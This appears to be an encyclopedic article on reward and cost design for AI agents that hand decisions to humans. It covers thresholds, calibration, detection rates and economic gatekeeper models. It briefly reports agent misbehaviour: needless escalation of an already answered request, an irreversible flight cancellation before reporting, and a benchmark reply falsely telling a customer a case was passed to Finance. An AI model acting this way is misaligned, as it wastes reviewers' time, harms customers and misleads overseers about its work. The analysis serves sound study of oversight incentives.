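# Incentive design for AI agents that escalate decisions to humans

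## What escalation is and how an AI agent can be charged for it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions itself, such as looking up records, writing messages or moving money. Many agents can also hand a decision to a human before they act, which engineers call escalation. Escalation guards against the agent's mistakes but takes up the time of people whose workload the agent is meant to reduce. Incentive design for escalation deals with the rewards and penalties that influence whether an agent asks a human or acts alone.

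Customer refunds are a good running example. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, because it requires judgement and involves exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The guide also advises companies to have a human oversee large refunds until they are confident in the agent. Suppose a shop's agent receives a claim for a damaged lamp, with a blurred photograph, from a customer who has claimed twice before. The agent can pay, refuse, or pass the claim to a supervisor, who will check the warehouse records for a few minutes and, we assume for simplicity, always decide correctly.

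The shop is the principal, meaning the person or organisation that the agent works for and that bears the real costs. Each escalation has a review cost, say $5, for the supervisor's time and the customer's wait. Each wrong decision by the agent has an error cost, say $100, whether the shop pays out on a false claim or loses an honest customer.

If the agent has a 90% chance of deciding the lamp claim correctly, acting alone costs the shop $10 on average and escalating costs $5, so the agent should send the claim to the supervisor. On a clearer claim, with a 98% chance, acting alone costs $2 on average, so the agent should decide it alone. An agent's escalation threshold is the probability of being right below which it escalates. A higher threshold means more escalation. The best threshold for this shop is 95%, which depends only on the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of a wrong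 decision. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models the decision this way and points out that agents face it even when nobody has drawn attention to it, since an agent that sends a reply or commits a code change has thereby chosen not to ask.

An agent under-escalates when it acts alone even though escalating would have been better for the principal in expectation, and over-escalates when it escalates even though acting alone would have been better. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) records an example of over-escalation from a simulated shop. A customer wanted a price difference as a gift card instead of a PayPal refund. The agent explained that it could no longer change the refund method, which was a complete answer, but then transferred the customer to a human.

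Under-escalation is harder to see, since a wrong decision an agent makes alone can look just like a right one. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) describe coding agents that fill gaps in a vague specification with confident assumptions and deliver plausible but wrong work. They argue that most tests of coding agents make this worse because a lucky guess earns the same score as asking a question. They also criticize asking too much, since an agent that asks fifty questions per task is slower than doing the work by hand.

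The principal wants the agent to show cost discipline, which means escalating only when the expected benefit exceeds the review cost, and doing its own share of the work first. That work matters because an agent that has not yet looked at the order history does not know what to ask the supervisor. Trinh and colleagues hid several gaps in each of their tasks and gave the model Claude Opus 4.6 a way to ask a simulated human about them. On database tasks, it asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description.

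All of this depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of being right. Calibration is how closely that estimate matches how often the agent is right. When a calibrated agent puts its chance at 90%, it is right nine times in ten. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a systematic bias in the estimate has the same effect as shifting the threshold, so an overconfident agent keeps too many cases and an underconfident one hands over too many. Under-escalation can therefore occur even when the incentives are sound, and a designer who finds it should check the agent's calibration before concluding that the reward is at fault.

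### Abstaining, clarifying and waiting for approval

Escalation means handing a decision, or a question the decision depends on, to a human with more authority or information before acting. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also includes in its definition that the agent's work stops until the higher authority responds. Several similar behaviours respond differently to incentives.

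Abstention is declining to answer, with no human taking over the case. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines it as "the refusal to answer a query". A chatbot can often stop there, but when an agent declines to decide a refund claim, somebody still has to decide it. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) compare two ways to train a model that can pass on cases. In the older approach, which they call rejection learning, the model incurs a fixed penalty each time it passes, whoever would take over the case. In their alternative, learning to defer, the loss from passing is the loss from the human's decision, and the designer may add a fixed penalty. They prove that the two approaches can be made equivalent if the human does equally well on every case.

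Human reviewers seldom do. Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that screens for melanoma and is poor at recognising a rare unpigmented form. If the program went by its uncertainty alone, it would pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the patient is better off with the program's uncertain guess. Likewise, the shop's agent has reason to escalate only when the supervisor is likely to do better by enough to be worth the $5.

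Writers use "abstention" and "escalation" in different ways. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts a request for clarification as abstention. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for work shared between people and agents, an agent that lacks evidence or authority declares that it abstains, and the software then opens an escalation to the right person. Under the narrower usage, the case becomes an escalation when that person takes it over.

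A report also does not count as escalation if it comes after an irreversible step, however it is worded. Liu and colleagues found agents that cancelled a customer's flight, discovered that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, and only then stopped to report the problem. A false claim to have escalated does not count either. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which a customer demands far more than the small credit the agent may offer, and a larger sum needs approval from the finance department. One wrong reply is to tell the customer that the agent has passed the request to Finance when it has not, which leaves the customer waiting while nobody has the case. Rewarding an agent for the words "I have escalated this" would reward that reply.

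A clarifying question goes back to the person who made the request, and the agent keeps the task. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) says a model should clarify if two plausible readings of the question lead to different answers, each of which it can reliably give, and abstain if it cannot give a reliable answer under any reading. The customer can tell the agent which of two lamps arrived broken, but cannot settle whether the shop's policy covers the breakage.

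Some questions are borderline cases of escalation. The CHAP document describes a support agent that finds two active orders when the customer has mentioned cancelling one. The agent sends a human a short question with fixed options, with a default if no answer comes in time, and then finishes the job itself. Such a question counts as escalation when it goes to the principal's own staff and the decision depends on their answer, because it takes up review time, though less than a full handover. The questions in Trinh and colleagues' test are of this kind.

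A mandatory approval step leaves the agent no choice about whether to escalate. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how developers can mark a tool, such as one that cancels an order, as needing approval. Whenever the model tries to use that tool, the software pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the action. The pause happens regardless of the model's confidence, so the model controls only whether to propose the action.

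Working systems mix fixed rules with discretion. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends a case to a human when the chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when its cost exceeds the agent's budget. Code can check the budget and the list of irreversible actions, but the agent usually has to estimate the chance of success, and an incentive can distort that estimate. Written policies also leave room for discretion. The retail agent in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service agents, is told to transfer a customer if and only if the request is outside the scope of its actions, but the agent has to judge which requests are outside that scope.

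### How an incentive reaches an agent

An AI agent isn't paid, so a penalty can't be taken out of its pay as it can with a human clerk. Incentives have to reach the agent through its training, its instructions, or the choices of the company that runs it.

The training route is reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks many times, and a program, a person or another model gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, the model acquires habits that nobody wrote down as rules. These habits stay in the parameters after training ends and affect the model's behavior even when nobody mentions a reward.

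The designer of such a reward can set an escalation charge, the amount deducted for each escalation, and an error charge, the amount deducted for each wrong action that is discovered. The detection rate is the share of the agent's wrong actions that are discovered and charged. An escalation charge can also be implicit. Trinh and colleagues trained a model on a reward derived from a score that combines the share of gaps the model asked about with the share of its questions that addressed a gap. Every question that doesn't address a gap lowers this score, even though nothing is explicitly deducted for asking.

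Training can also end in policy collapse, where the agent always takes one option, or never takes it, regardless of the case. A model that has almost stopped escalating, for example, produces almost no escalations for the reward to score, so further training has little chance of restoring the behaviour. An average score may hide the collapse if most test cases happen to favour the option the agent still takes. Liu and colleagues guard against this by testing in pairs. Each task on which the agent should act is paired with a version, altered in one detail, on which it should hold back. The agent earns credit only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

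An easier method is to state the stakes in the instructions that the agent receives with each task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, for instance, told their models, "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the statement can affect the model only while it is in the input. Strictly speaking, the agent isn't charged anything, since no deduction follows if it ignores the statement. The effect depends on whether the model takes the numbers into account when it decides.

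Finally, the company using an agent can penalize escalation through the way it chooses and adjusts the agent. Firms compare versions of an agent, rewrite its instructions and keep what scores well on the measures they watch, such as the share of cases closed without a human. The software company Atlassian calls this share the containment rate and warns that it doesn't show whether customers got the help they needed. The rate falls when the agent escalates a claim and rises when the agent wrongly refuses one and the customer gives up.

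Prices can also discourage escalation. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, the software firm Intercom earns $0.99 when its support agent Fin answers and the customer asks for no further help, and nothing when Fin escalates by default. A frustrated customer who simply leaves after an answer counts as resolved. Fin itself pays nothing, but Intercom forgoes $0.99 on each such escalation and also adjusts Fin, so it has a motive to make Fin escalate less. The price list alone does not show that anyone acts on that motive. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that a similar arrangement, with no charge for most escalated cases, aligns the seller's interests with the buyer's. Intercom has since extended payment to handovers that the buyer has set up in advance, and its *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) concedes that the old measure recognised value only when no human took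 part.

### Costs and charges

Escalation places a burden on the principal whether or not anyone measures it. A charge for escalating is a number that somebody writes into a reward, states in an instruction or builds into a measure. The charge may not match the burden, and the agent's training responds only to the charge.

The shop's two claims show how much the difference can matter. Assume the agent is perfectly calibrated and always takes the option with the smaller expected deduction. The real costs stay at $5 for a review and $100 for an error.

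| Escalation charge | Error charge | Detection rate | Lamp claim (90% sure) | Clearer claim (98% sure) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | 100% | escalates | escalates: over-escalation |
| $5 | $100 | 100% | escalates | acts alone |
| $20 | $100 | 100% | acts alone: under-escalation | acts alone |
| $5 | $100 | 25% | acts alone: under-escalation | acts alone |

When escalation is free, the agent wastes the supervisor's time on the clearer claim. When both charges equal the real costs and every error is found, the agent escalates the lamp claim and keeps the clearer one, as the shop would want. An escalation charge of $20 makes the agent keep the lamp claim too, which loses the shop an average of $5 each time. In the last row, the escalation charge equals the real cost, but the agent still keeps the lamp claim because the shop discovers only one error in four, which reduces the expected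 deduction for acting alone from $10 to $2.50.

In theory, then, an agent charged for every escalation can still escalate the right cases. Real agents may be badly calibrated, ignore the stakes they read about, or learn a cruder policy in training than the one the reward favors. The question for both theory and experiment is therefore whether charging for escalation in itself causes under-escalation, or only charging wrongly does.

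## The charge at which an agent escalates the right cases

In theory, whether an escalation charge causes under-escalation depends on its size relative to the deduction the agent can expect for a wrong action. This follows from comparing the escalation threshold that is best for the principal with the one that maximises the agent's reward.

### The principal's best threshold

Suppose the agent has probability p of deciding a case correctly, and the human reviewer is always right. If the agent acts alone, the principal's expected loss is (1 − p) × error cost. If the agent escalates, the principal pays the review cost for certain. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

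p < 1 − review cost / error cost.

The right-hand side is the principal's best threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold minimises the expected cost when the agent is perfectly calibrated.

In an example with 1,000 decisions, the agent's probability of being right is spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. A review costs 1 and an error costs 4, so the best threshold for escalation is 0.75. The agent escalates the 500 cases below the threshold, at a cost of 500. It decides the other 500 itself with an average probability of 0.875 of being right, so it makes 62.5 errors on average, which cost 250 and bring the total to 750. If the agent decided every case itself, it would make 250 errors on average, at a cost of 1,000. Escalating every case would also cost 1,000.

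The first 500 reviews cost 500 and cover the least certain cases, where they prevent 187.5 errors that would have cost 750. Reviewing the remaining 500 cases would cost another 500 but prevent only 62.5 errors, worth 250. A slightly wrong threshold does little harm, since the total cost at a threshold t is 750 + 4,000 × (t − 0.75)². A threshold of 0.70 costs the principal only 10 more than the best threshold, 0.75.

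The rule is much older than AI agents. Engineers who built machines to read printed characters had to decide when a machine should reject a smudged character instead of guessing. Chow (1957) treated this as a problem of statistical decision theory and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) then described the best rejection rule and the general relation between the rates of error and rejection. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state what engineers now call Chow's rule, which rejects an item when the probability of its most likely class is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, point out that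 rejected items typically go to a slower procedure such as classification by hand. Rejection in these systems was therefore often an early form of escalation.

Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.81 sends 20 more cases to the reviewer, and the agent would have got about a fifth of them wrong. Adding up these errors for every step from a given threshold to 1 gives the number of errors that remain at that threshold. A principal with a well-calibrated agent could use this to estimate how many errors have gone undetected.

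The rule also applies when the stakes differ between cases. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), each case has its own rejection cost and therefore its own threshold. Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop $20 on a claim for a vase and $500 on a claim for a dining table. With a $5 review, the best thresholds are 75% for the vase and 99% for the table. A reward with a flat error charge of $100 and an escalation charge of $5 would set both at 95%, so the agent would escalate too many vase claims and too few table claims.

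The two possible mistakes on one claim can also differ in cost. Under the general form of Chow's rule in *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025), an agent should reject, which here means escalate, when the expected loss from its intended decision is at least the cost of rejecting. Suppose refusing an honest customer costs the shop $160 and paying a false claim costs $40. If the agent is 90% sure a claim is false and intends to refuse it, the expected loss is $16 and it should escalate. If it is 90% sure the claim is honest and intends to pay, the expected loss is $4 and it should go ahead. The agent is equally confident in both cases, so a single confidence threshold would get one of them wrong.

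### The agent's own threshold

Now suppose that training has produced an agent that minimises its expected deductions. Acting alone exposes it to the error charge only if it is wrong and someone finds out, so the expected deduction is (1 − p) × detection rate × error charge. Escalating costs it the escalation charge. The agent therefore escalates when

p < 1 − escalation charge / (detection rate × error charge).

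The agent under-escalates when this threshold is lower than the principal's, which happens when the ratio of the escalation charge to the expected error charge is higher than the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. Doubling both charges does not change which cases the agent escalates. In the example, an escalation charge of 100 does no harm if the error charge is 400 and the principal finds every error, while an escalation charge of 0.1 stops all escalation if the error charge is 0.2.

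The table applies the formula to the 1,000 decisions. The real costs stay at 1 for a review and 4 for an error, and the agent is perfectly calibrated throughout.

| Escalation charge | Error charge | Detection rate | Agent's threshold | Cases escalated | Wrong decisions | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% | 1.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 100% | 0.75 | 500 | 62.5 | 750 |
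| 2 | 4 | 100% | 0.50 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 80% | 0.69 | 375 | 98 | 766 |
| 1 | 4 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 0.75 | 500 | 62.5 | 750 |

As with the lamp claim earlier, both charges in the fifth row match the real costs, but the principal misses too many errors. Even on the hardest case, the expected deduction for acting alone is only 1, no more than the charge for escalating, so the agent never escalates and the real cost rises to 1,000.

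This loss would not appear in the principal's records. An agent that never escalates makes 250 errors, of which the principal finds 125, so its recorded cost is 500. An agent that uses the right threshold has a recorded cost of 625, made up of 500 for reviews and 125 for the errors the principal finds. A manager who compares recorded costs will choose the agent that never escalates, although it costs 250 more when undetected errors are included.

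Doubling the error charge restores the right threshold, as the last row shows, and so does halving the escalation charge. Either correction requires an estimate of the detection rate and assumes that the rate is the same for every kind of error, which may be false. A payment on a false claim may show up in the accounts, while a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may simply leave. If the principal finds a quarter or less of some kind of error, an agent charged 1 for escalating and 4 for a detected error has no incentive to escalate those cases, even when it is certain to be wrong.

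### Rewards for right decisions

So far the agent has only faced deductions. Many training rewards also give points for success. Say the agent earns +a for a right decision, −b for a wrong one and −k for escalating. Acting alone earns p × a − (1 − p) × b on average, and escalating earns −k. The agent escalates when

p < (b − k) / (a + b).

This is the earlier formula in another form. An agent that escalates gives up the a points it could have earned and loses another k, so its full escalation charge is a + k. A wrong decision leaves it a + b points worse off than a right one. Points for success therefore act as a charge for escalating even when k is zero.

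This implicit charge is easy to overlook. With a = 1, b = 3 and k = 0, the threshold is 0.75, which is what the principal in the example wants. If the designer notices that reviews cost 1 but the reward deducts nothing for them, and therefore sets k = 1, the threshold drops to 0.5 and the agent stops escalating altogether.

An ordinary accuracy score gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so b = 0. The threshold is then −k/a, which is never above zero. Even with no charge for escalating, the agent has no reason to escalate, because a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right has a higher expected score than the zero points it would get for escalating. To set the threshold at 0.75 with this score, the designer would have to give the agent 0.75 points for every escalation.

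There is another way to score an escalated case, which is to credit the agent with the outcome of the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer is right with probability q, escalating earns q × a − (1 − q) × b − k on average, and the agent escalates when

p < q − k / (a + b).

Under this reward, even a plain accuracy score (a = 1, b = 0) can produce sensible escalation, since a charge of 0.25 gives the threshold of 0.75 when the reviewer is always right. The reward also accounts for the reviewer's mistakes, much as learning to defer does when a model is trained to pass cases to a reviewer. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, the principal's best threshold is 0.9 − 1/4 = 0.65, because a review costs 1 and still leaves a 10% chance of error. An agent with a = 1, b = 3 and k = 1 has the same threshold. At 0.65, the 1,000 decisions cost the principal 910, compared with 950 at 0.75 and 1,400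 if the agent escalated everything.

### When the agent misjudges its own chances

The formulas assume that the agent knows p, its probability of being right. An agent that overestimates p by 0.1 escalates when the true p is below 0.65 instead of 0.75. It keeps 200 cases that it should escalate, which raises the total cost from 750 to 790.

If the designer knows about the overconfidence, a lower escalation charge can offset it. At a charge of 0.6, the agent escalates whenever its estimate is below 0.85, so it again escalates when its true probability is below 0.75. An agent that underestimates by 0.1 needs a higher charge, 1.4. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of such a bias in either direction. If the bias disappears, for instance because a new version of the model is better calibrated, a charge of 0.6 is too low. The agent would then escalate everything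 below 0.85, and the cost would again be 790.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. If the threshold is 0.8, an agent makes the same choice whether it puts its chance of being right at 0.88 or 0.96. Calibration therefore matters mainly for cases that an error could push across the threshold.

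A bias that varies between kinds of cases is harder to correct. Suppose that half of the 1,000 decisions concern refunds, on which the agent overestimates its chances by 0.1, and half concern exchanges, on which it underestimates them by 0.1. Its average bias is zero, but the cost is 790, and no single escalation charge can reduce it. Lowering the charge helps with refunds but does at least as much harm with exchanges. Separate charges of 0.6 for refunds and 1.4 for exchanges would return the cost to 750.

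Something similar occurs in real models. GPT-5-mini, one of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested, estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loan applications and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

Fumera and colleagues studied the same difficulty in image classifiers. They show that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exactly right, and that if the errors in those probabilities differ between classes, there may be no single threshold that restores the best decisions. They propose a separate threshold for each class. In a test that involved telling crops apart in optical and radar images of farmland, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at every rejection rate up to 20%. However, they tuned both rules on the same pixels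 they used to measure accuracy, which favours the rule with more thresholds.

### Escalating partway through a task

An agent usually works through a task in steps and can escalate after any of them. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) models the decision to escalate as an optimal-stopping problem, in which a decision-maker must choose when to stop gathering evidence and act. In the paper, a small "junior" model hands over to a stronger "senior" model rather than a human, but the same calculation applies to a human reviewer, with different costs.

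The task has T steps. After each one, the junior updates b, its probability that its finished answer will be right. Every further step costs κ, handing over costs γ, and a wrong final answer costs L. The senior is right with probability q. After step t, handing over costs γ + (1 − q)L in expectation, while finishing alone costs (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. If these are the only two options, the junior should hand over when

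b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step, the final term is zero and the threshold is q − γ/L, the same as for the fallible reviewer above. Earlier in the task, the threshold is higher because handing over also saves the cost of the remaining steps.

This comparison leaves out the option of taking one more step before deciding. In the earlier example, the principal has a review cost of 1 and an error cost of 4. If the agent is 70% sure, acting costs 1.2 on average and escalating costs 1. Suppose a database lookup costing 0.05 would leave the agent either 95% or 45% sure, with equal probability. At 95% it acts, at an expected cost of 0.2, and at 45% it escalates, at a cost of 1. The average cost, including the lookup, is 0.65. The lookup helps because the agent can use the result to choose between acting and escalating, even though its average confidence afterwards is still 70%.

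Shaikh measured the value of waiting in a simulation with 40 steps per task. The junior is right 60% of the time and the senior 90%. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for a step. The simple formula starts with a threshold of 0.83, so the junior hands over 62% of tasks after a single step. With this formula, 93.4% of answers are right, and the penalties for steps and handovers total 0.129 per task. The optimal policy, which Shaikh computes backwards from the last step, keeps the threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end and then raises it to 0.75. With this policy, the junior hands over only 40% of tasks, 96.0% of answers are right, and the same penalties total 0.111 per task.

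When Shaikh raised the penalty for each step to 0.02, the optimal threshold was close to 1 for the first 20 steps, so the junior should hand over almost immediately instead of waiting. Shaikh claimed in an earlier version of the paper that the optimal threshold always rises as the task goes on, but has since retracted this.

A refund agent should usually wait before escalating, since looking up an order costs far less than a supervisor's time. This gives a mathematical reason for an agent to do its share of the work before asking for help. However, the model assumes that nothing the agent does before its final answer can cause harm. A real agent may send a message or move money partway through a task, and it should resolve its doubts before such a step. The agent's reward must also include a charge for steps or time. Otherwise, the agent has no reason to escalate before the last step, however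 hopeless the task looks.

*Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies similar sequential reasoning to human checks of AI judgements, but to test how common something is across many items rather than to decide each item well.

Shaikh also shows that if the junior uses the simple threshold above, poor estimates add an expected loss of at most L times the average gap between its estimate and the true probability. A wrong estimate changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. The added loss is then L times the distance from the true probability to the threshold, and that distance is at most the gap between the estimate and the true probability.

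Shaikh concludes from this that improving calibration matters more than improving the decision rule. The bound does not establish that, because it is only an upper limit. For the agent that overestimates its chances by 0.1, it allows a loss of up to 400 over the 1,000 decisions, while the actual loss is 40. In Shaikh's own simulation, the optimal policy beat the simple formula even though both used the same accurate estimates. Good calibration also cannot make up for a badly chosen charge. The bound holds only at the threshold where acting and escalating have the same expected loss. In Shaikh's example, a junior with a misplaced threshold of 0.5 estimates its chance at 0.51 when the truth is 0.49, and this error of 0.02 leads to a loss of 0.26.

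Calibration is also not enough if the agent cannot tell its easy cases from its hard ones. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 0.75 on each of the 1,000 decisions is perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 75% of them. But it has no way to choose which cases to escalate, and the principal pays 1,000 whatever the agent does. Shaikh therefore recommends judging estimates by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Unlike a calibration check, it penalises this agent for failing to distinguish between cases.

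The most damaging cases are those in which the agent is wrong but looks right. Shaikh added such cases to the simulation by giving some failing attempts the signals of successful ones. When 30% of failures were of this kind, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks that the junior handed over fell from 47% to 37%. The junior under-escalated even though no cost or charge had changed. A lower escalation charge can correct an agent that is equally overconfident about every case, because its estimates still rank the cases correctly, but it cannot help the agent distinguish failures that look exactly like successes.

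Shaikh tested part of the theory on 257 short programming tasks. The junior was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, and the senior was a 7-billion-parameter version. On its own, the junior solved 62.3% of the tasks, and the senior solved 80.9%. A simple statistical model estimated the junior's chance of success from how uncertain it was about each word or symbol it wrote. By the end of an attempt, the estimate ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 76% of the time, but at the start it did hardly better than chance.

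With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the junior model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through. Together the two models solved 74.7% of the tasks and wrote slightly less text than the junior would have written alone. Letting the junior always finish before deciding whether to hand over took about 40% more text to reach nearly the same accuracy. The senior also failed on 43 of the junior's 97 unsolved tasks, so handing over could not help with every failure.

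The test covers one pair of models in a single run and uses a fixed threshold rather than the optimal policy. It also counts words from the larger and smaller models equally, which makes early handover look better than it is. If a human replaced the senior, the text saved by stopping early would matter little compared with the reviewer's time. The junior's estimate was most reliable at the end of its attempt, so an agent that escalates to people would usually do better to finish a draft first, provided that drafting does no harm.

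## When the agent or its human reviewer has interests of its own

The calculations so far treated the agent's chance of being right as fixed and assumed that the reviewer examines every escalated case properly. Incentives can change both. An agent can often improve its chances by working longer on a case, and a reviewer can approve a case after barely reading it. Economists have studied these problems mostly in people, such as family doctors, lawyers and call-centre workers, but their models can apply to an AI agent even if it doesn't want anything. If its training reward deducts points for computing time, training favours habits that save computing time, whether or not they serve the principal.

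### Passing a case up untried

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of deciding a case correctly at first sight. Searching the records and reasoning further raises the chance to 90% but reduces its reward by 0.3. The principal finds every error and deducts 4 for each. On average, the agent loses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if it acts at first sight and 0.3 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.7 if it works on the case before acting. If it escalates the case without working on it, it loses only the escalation penalty, so it does that whenever the penalty is below 0.7.

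If a review really costs 1, as in the earlier example, the principal pays 1 for something the agent could have done for 0.7. An escalation charge can therefore be too low as well as too high. Even if the work cost the agent nothing, it would still expect to lose 0.4 through its remaining errors, so it would escalate without trying the task at any charge below 0.4.

Working on a case often also shows the agent how hard the case is. Suppose that after working, the agent is certain of its answer in 80% of cases and has only a 50% chance of being right in the other 20%, so it is still right 90% of the time overall. The principal now does best if the agent works on every case and escalates only the uncertain 20%.

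| Escalation charge | What the agent does | Real cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | escalates every case untried | 1.00 |
| 1 | works on every case, escalates the uncertain fifth | 0.50 |
| 3 | works on every case, escalates none | 0.70 |

Any escalation charge between 0.375 and 2 produces the behaviour in the middle row. Below 0.375, the agent does better to escalate every case without working on it than to work on every case and escalate a fifth of them. Above 2, it does better to guess than to escalate, because a guess has a 50% chance of incurring the error charge of 4. The actual review cost of 1 is well inside this range, but the range shrinks when the principal misses errors. If the principal detects only 50% of errors, the upper limit falls to 1. Below a detection rate of about 23%, no escalation charge works, because the agent always does better to either guess or escalate without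 working on the case first.

Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, study a firm with a similar problem. A front-line worker, the gatekeeper, diagnoses each customer's problem and then either treats it or refers the customer to a specialist. The more complex the problem, the less likely the gatekeeper's treatment is to succeed. The firm could work out the best referral rate if it knew the gatekeeper's ability and the complexity of the problems, but only the gatekeeper knows these. Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based on the referral rate alone does not always lead to the best result, and that the firm may also have to pay a bonus based on the number of customers.

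In the example above, the best escalation rate is 20%, but an agent rewarded only for hitting that rate could escalate a random fifth of cases and guess at the rest. That would cost the principal 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.48 per case, almost three times the lowest achievable cost.

Shumsky and Pinker also consider gatekeepers with two levels of ability. The firm may get the best result by offering two contracts, so that each type chooses the one meant for it, or a single contract under which both types decide correctly. For AI agents, charges equal to the real costs have the same effect as the single contract. The best threshold depends on the review cost and the error cost, so a weak model and a strong one should have the same threshold, although the weak one will escalate more often. A company that holds the weak model to the strong model's escalation rate will make it keep cases it should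 hand over.

A bonus for volume gives workers a reason to hand over slow cases, because they can then start on the next one. Hathaway, Kagan and Dada (2021), in *The Gatekeeper’s Dilemma*, model a call-centre worker who earns a reward for each request solved and may pay a charge for each transfer. Suppose the first attempt takes one minute and solves 60% of requests, the second takes four more minutes and solves the rest, and another request is always waiting. At a reward of 1 per solved request, a worker who always makes the second attempt earns 0.38 a minute, while one who transfers after the first earns 0.60. Transferring earns more unless the charge exceeds about 0.54. In their experiments, people reacted to such a charge more strongly than the payoffs warranted.

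An AI agent whose training scores each task separately has no incentive to give up a slow case just to move on to the next one, unless the reward penalizes time spent.

Malcomson (2003), in *Health Service Gatekeepers*, examines how much doctors who control patients' access to specialists should find out before deciding. Incentive contracts give these doctors too little reason to investigate further when the expected cost of treatment exceeds its benefit. Malcomson finds that doctors who must pay for treatment out of a fixed fee instead have too much reason to investigate when the expected cost is below the benefit. One explanation is that the doctor keeps the whole saving if the investigation gives a reason to withhold treatment, while the patient loses the benefit. An agent that is penalized for every review but not for its errors is in a similar position.

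An agent that escalates can shorten the reviewer's job by writing a clear summary. If the summary takes 0.1 units of the agent's effort and saves the reviewer 0.4, the principal wants it written. A flat charge per escalation gives the agent no reason to write it, because the charge is the same either way. Charging the agent for the time the reviewer spends would make the summary worth the effort.

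### Profiting from the cases an agent keeps

Workers may also hold on to a case because they earn something from it. Garicano and Santos (2004), in *Referrals*, model a less skilled professional who receives a case, such as an injured client's claim, and diagnoses whether its value is high or low. The professional can handle it alone or refer it to a more skilled expert. Skill, effort and the value of the case multiply one another, so the expert adds most to the valuable cases. Only the person who diagnosed the case knows its value, and nobody can observe how hard someone else works.

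A fixed price for each referral fails here. In one example, the less skilled professional earns about 1.70 by keeping a high-value case and 0.79 by keeping a low-value one, and could earn 0.20 elsewhere after referring either. The professional will refer the high-value case only if the price is at least 1.50, but at that price will refer the low-value case too. A fixed price does work when the expert diagnoses cases and passes the simple ones down, because experts prefer to keep the valuable cases anyway.

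In the previous section, a flat charge sorted the cases correctly. The agent expected the largest deductions on the cases the principal most wanted escalated, so it escalated those first. In Garicano and Santos's model, however, the cases that most need an expert are also the most profitable to keep. Whether a flat charge or bonus can work depends on whether the agent's reward makes the cases that most need escalating the least or the most profitable to keep.

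An AI sales agent could easily face the second situation. Suppose it closes 60% of the orders it handles, while a human colleague closes 90% and costs $5 in time per order. Handing the human a $100 order brings in another $30 on average, so the company wants the agent to escalate it. Handing over a $10 order brings in only another $3, less than the human's time costs, so the company wants the agent to keep it. If the agent's reward is a tenth of the sales it closes itself, it earns an average of 6 points by keeping the large order and 0.6 by keeping the small one. A flat bonus for escalating would have to exceed 6 points before the agent gave up the large order, and the agent would then hand over every small order as well.

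Sharing the result solves this. If the agent's reward is a tenth of the sale, whoever closes it, minus 0.5 points for the colleague's time when it escalates, the agent earns 8.5 points by escalating the large order and 6 by keeping it. It earns 0.4 points by escalating the small order and 0.6 by keeping it. The reward for escalating to a fallible reviewer in the previous section worked the same way.

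Sharing is harder among people because they have to divide real money. An expert who receives only part of the proceeds works less hard. Garicano and Santos also identify a conflict over blame. To discourage people from passing off weak cases as strong, the contract has to pay the referrer little when the result is poor. The rest goes to the expert, who can then gain by doing little work and claiming that the case was weak. As the valuable cases become more valuable, this conflict grows until nobody refers them and the less skilled professional keeps every case.

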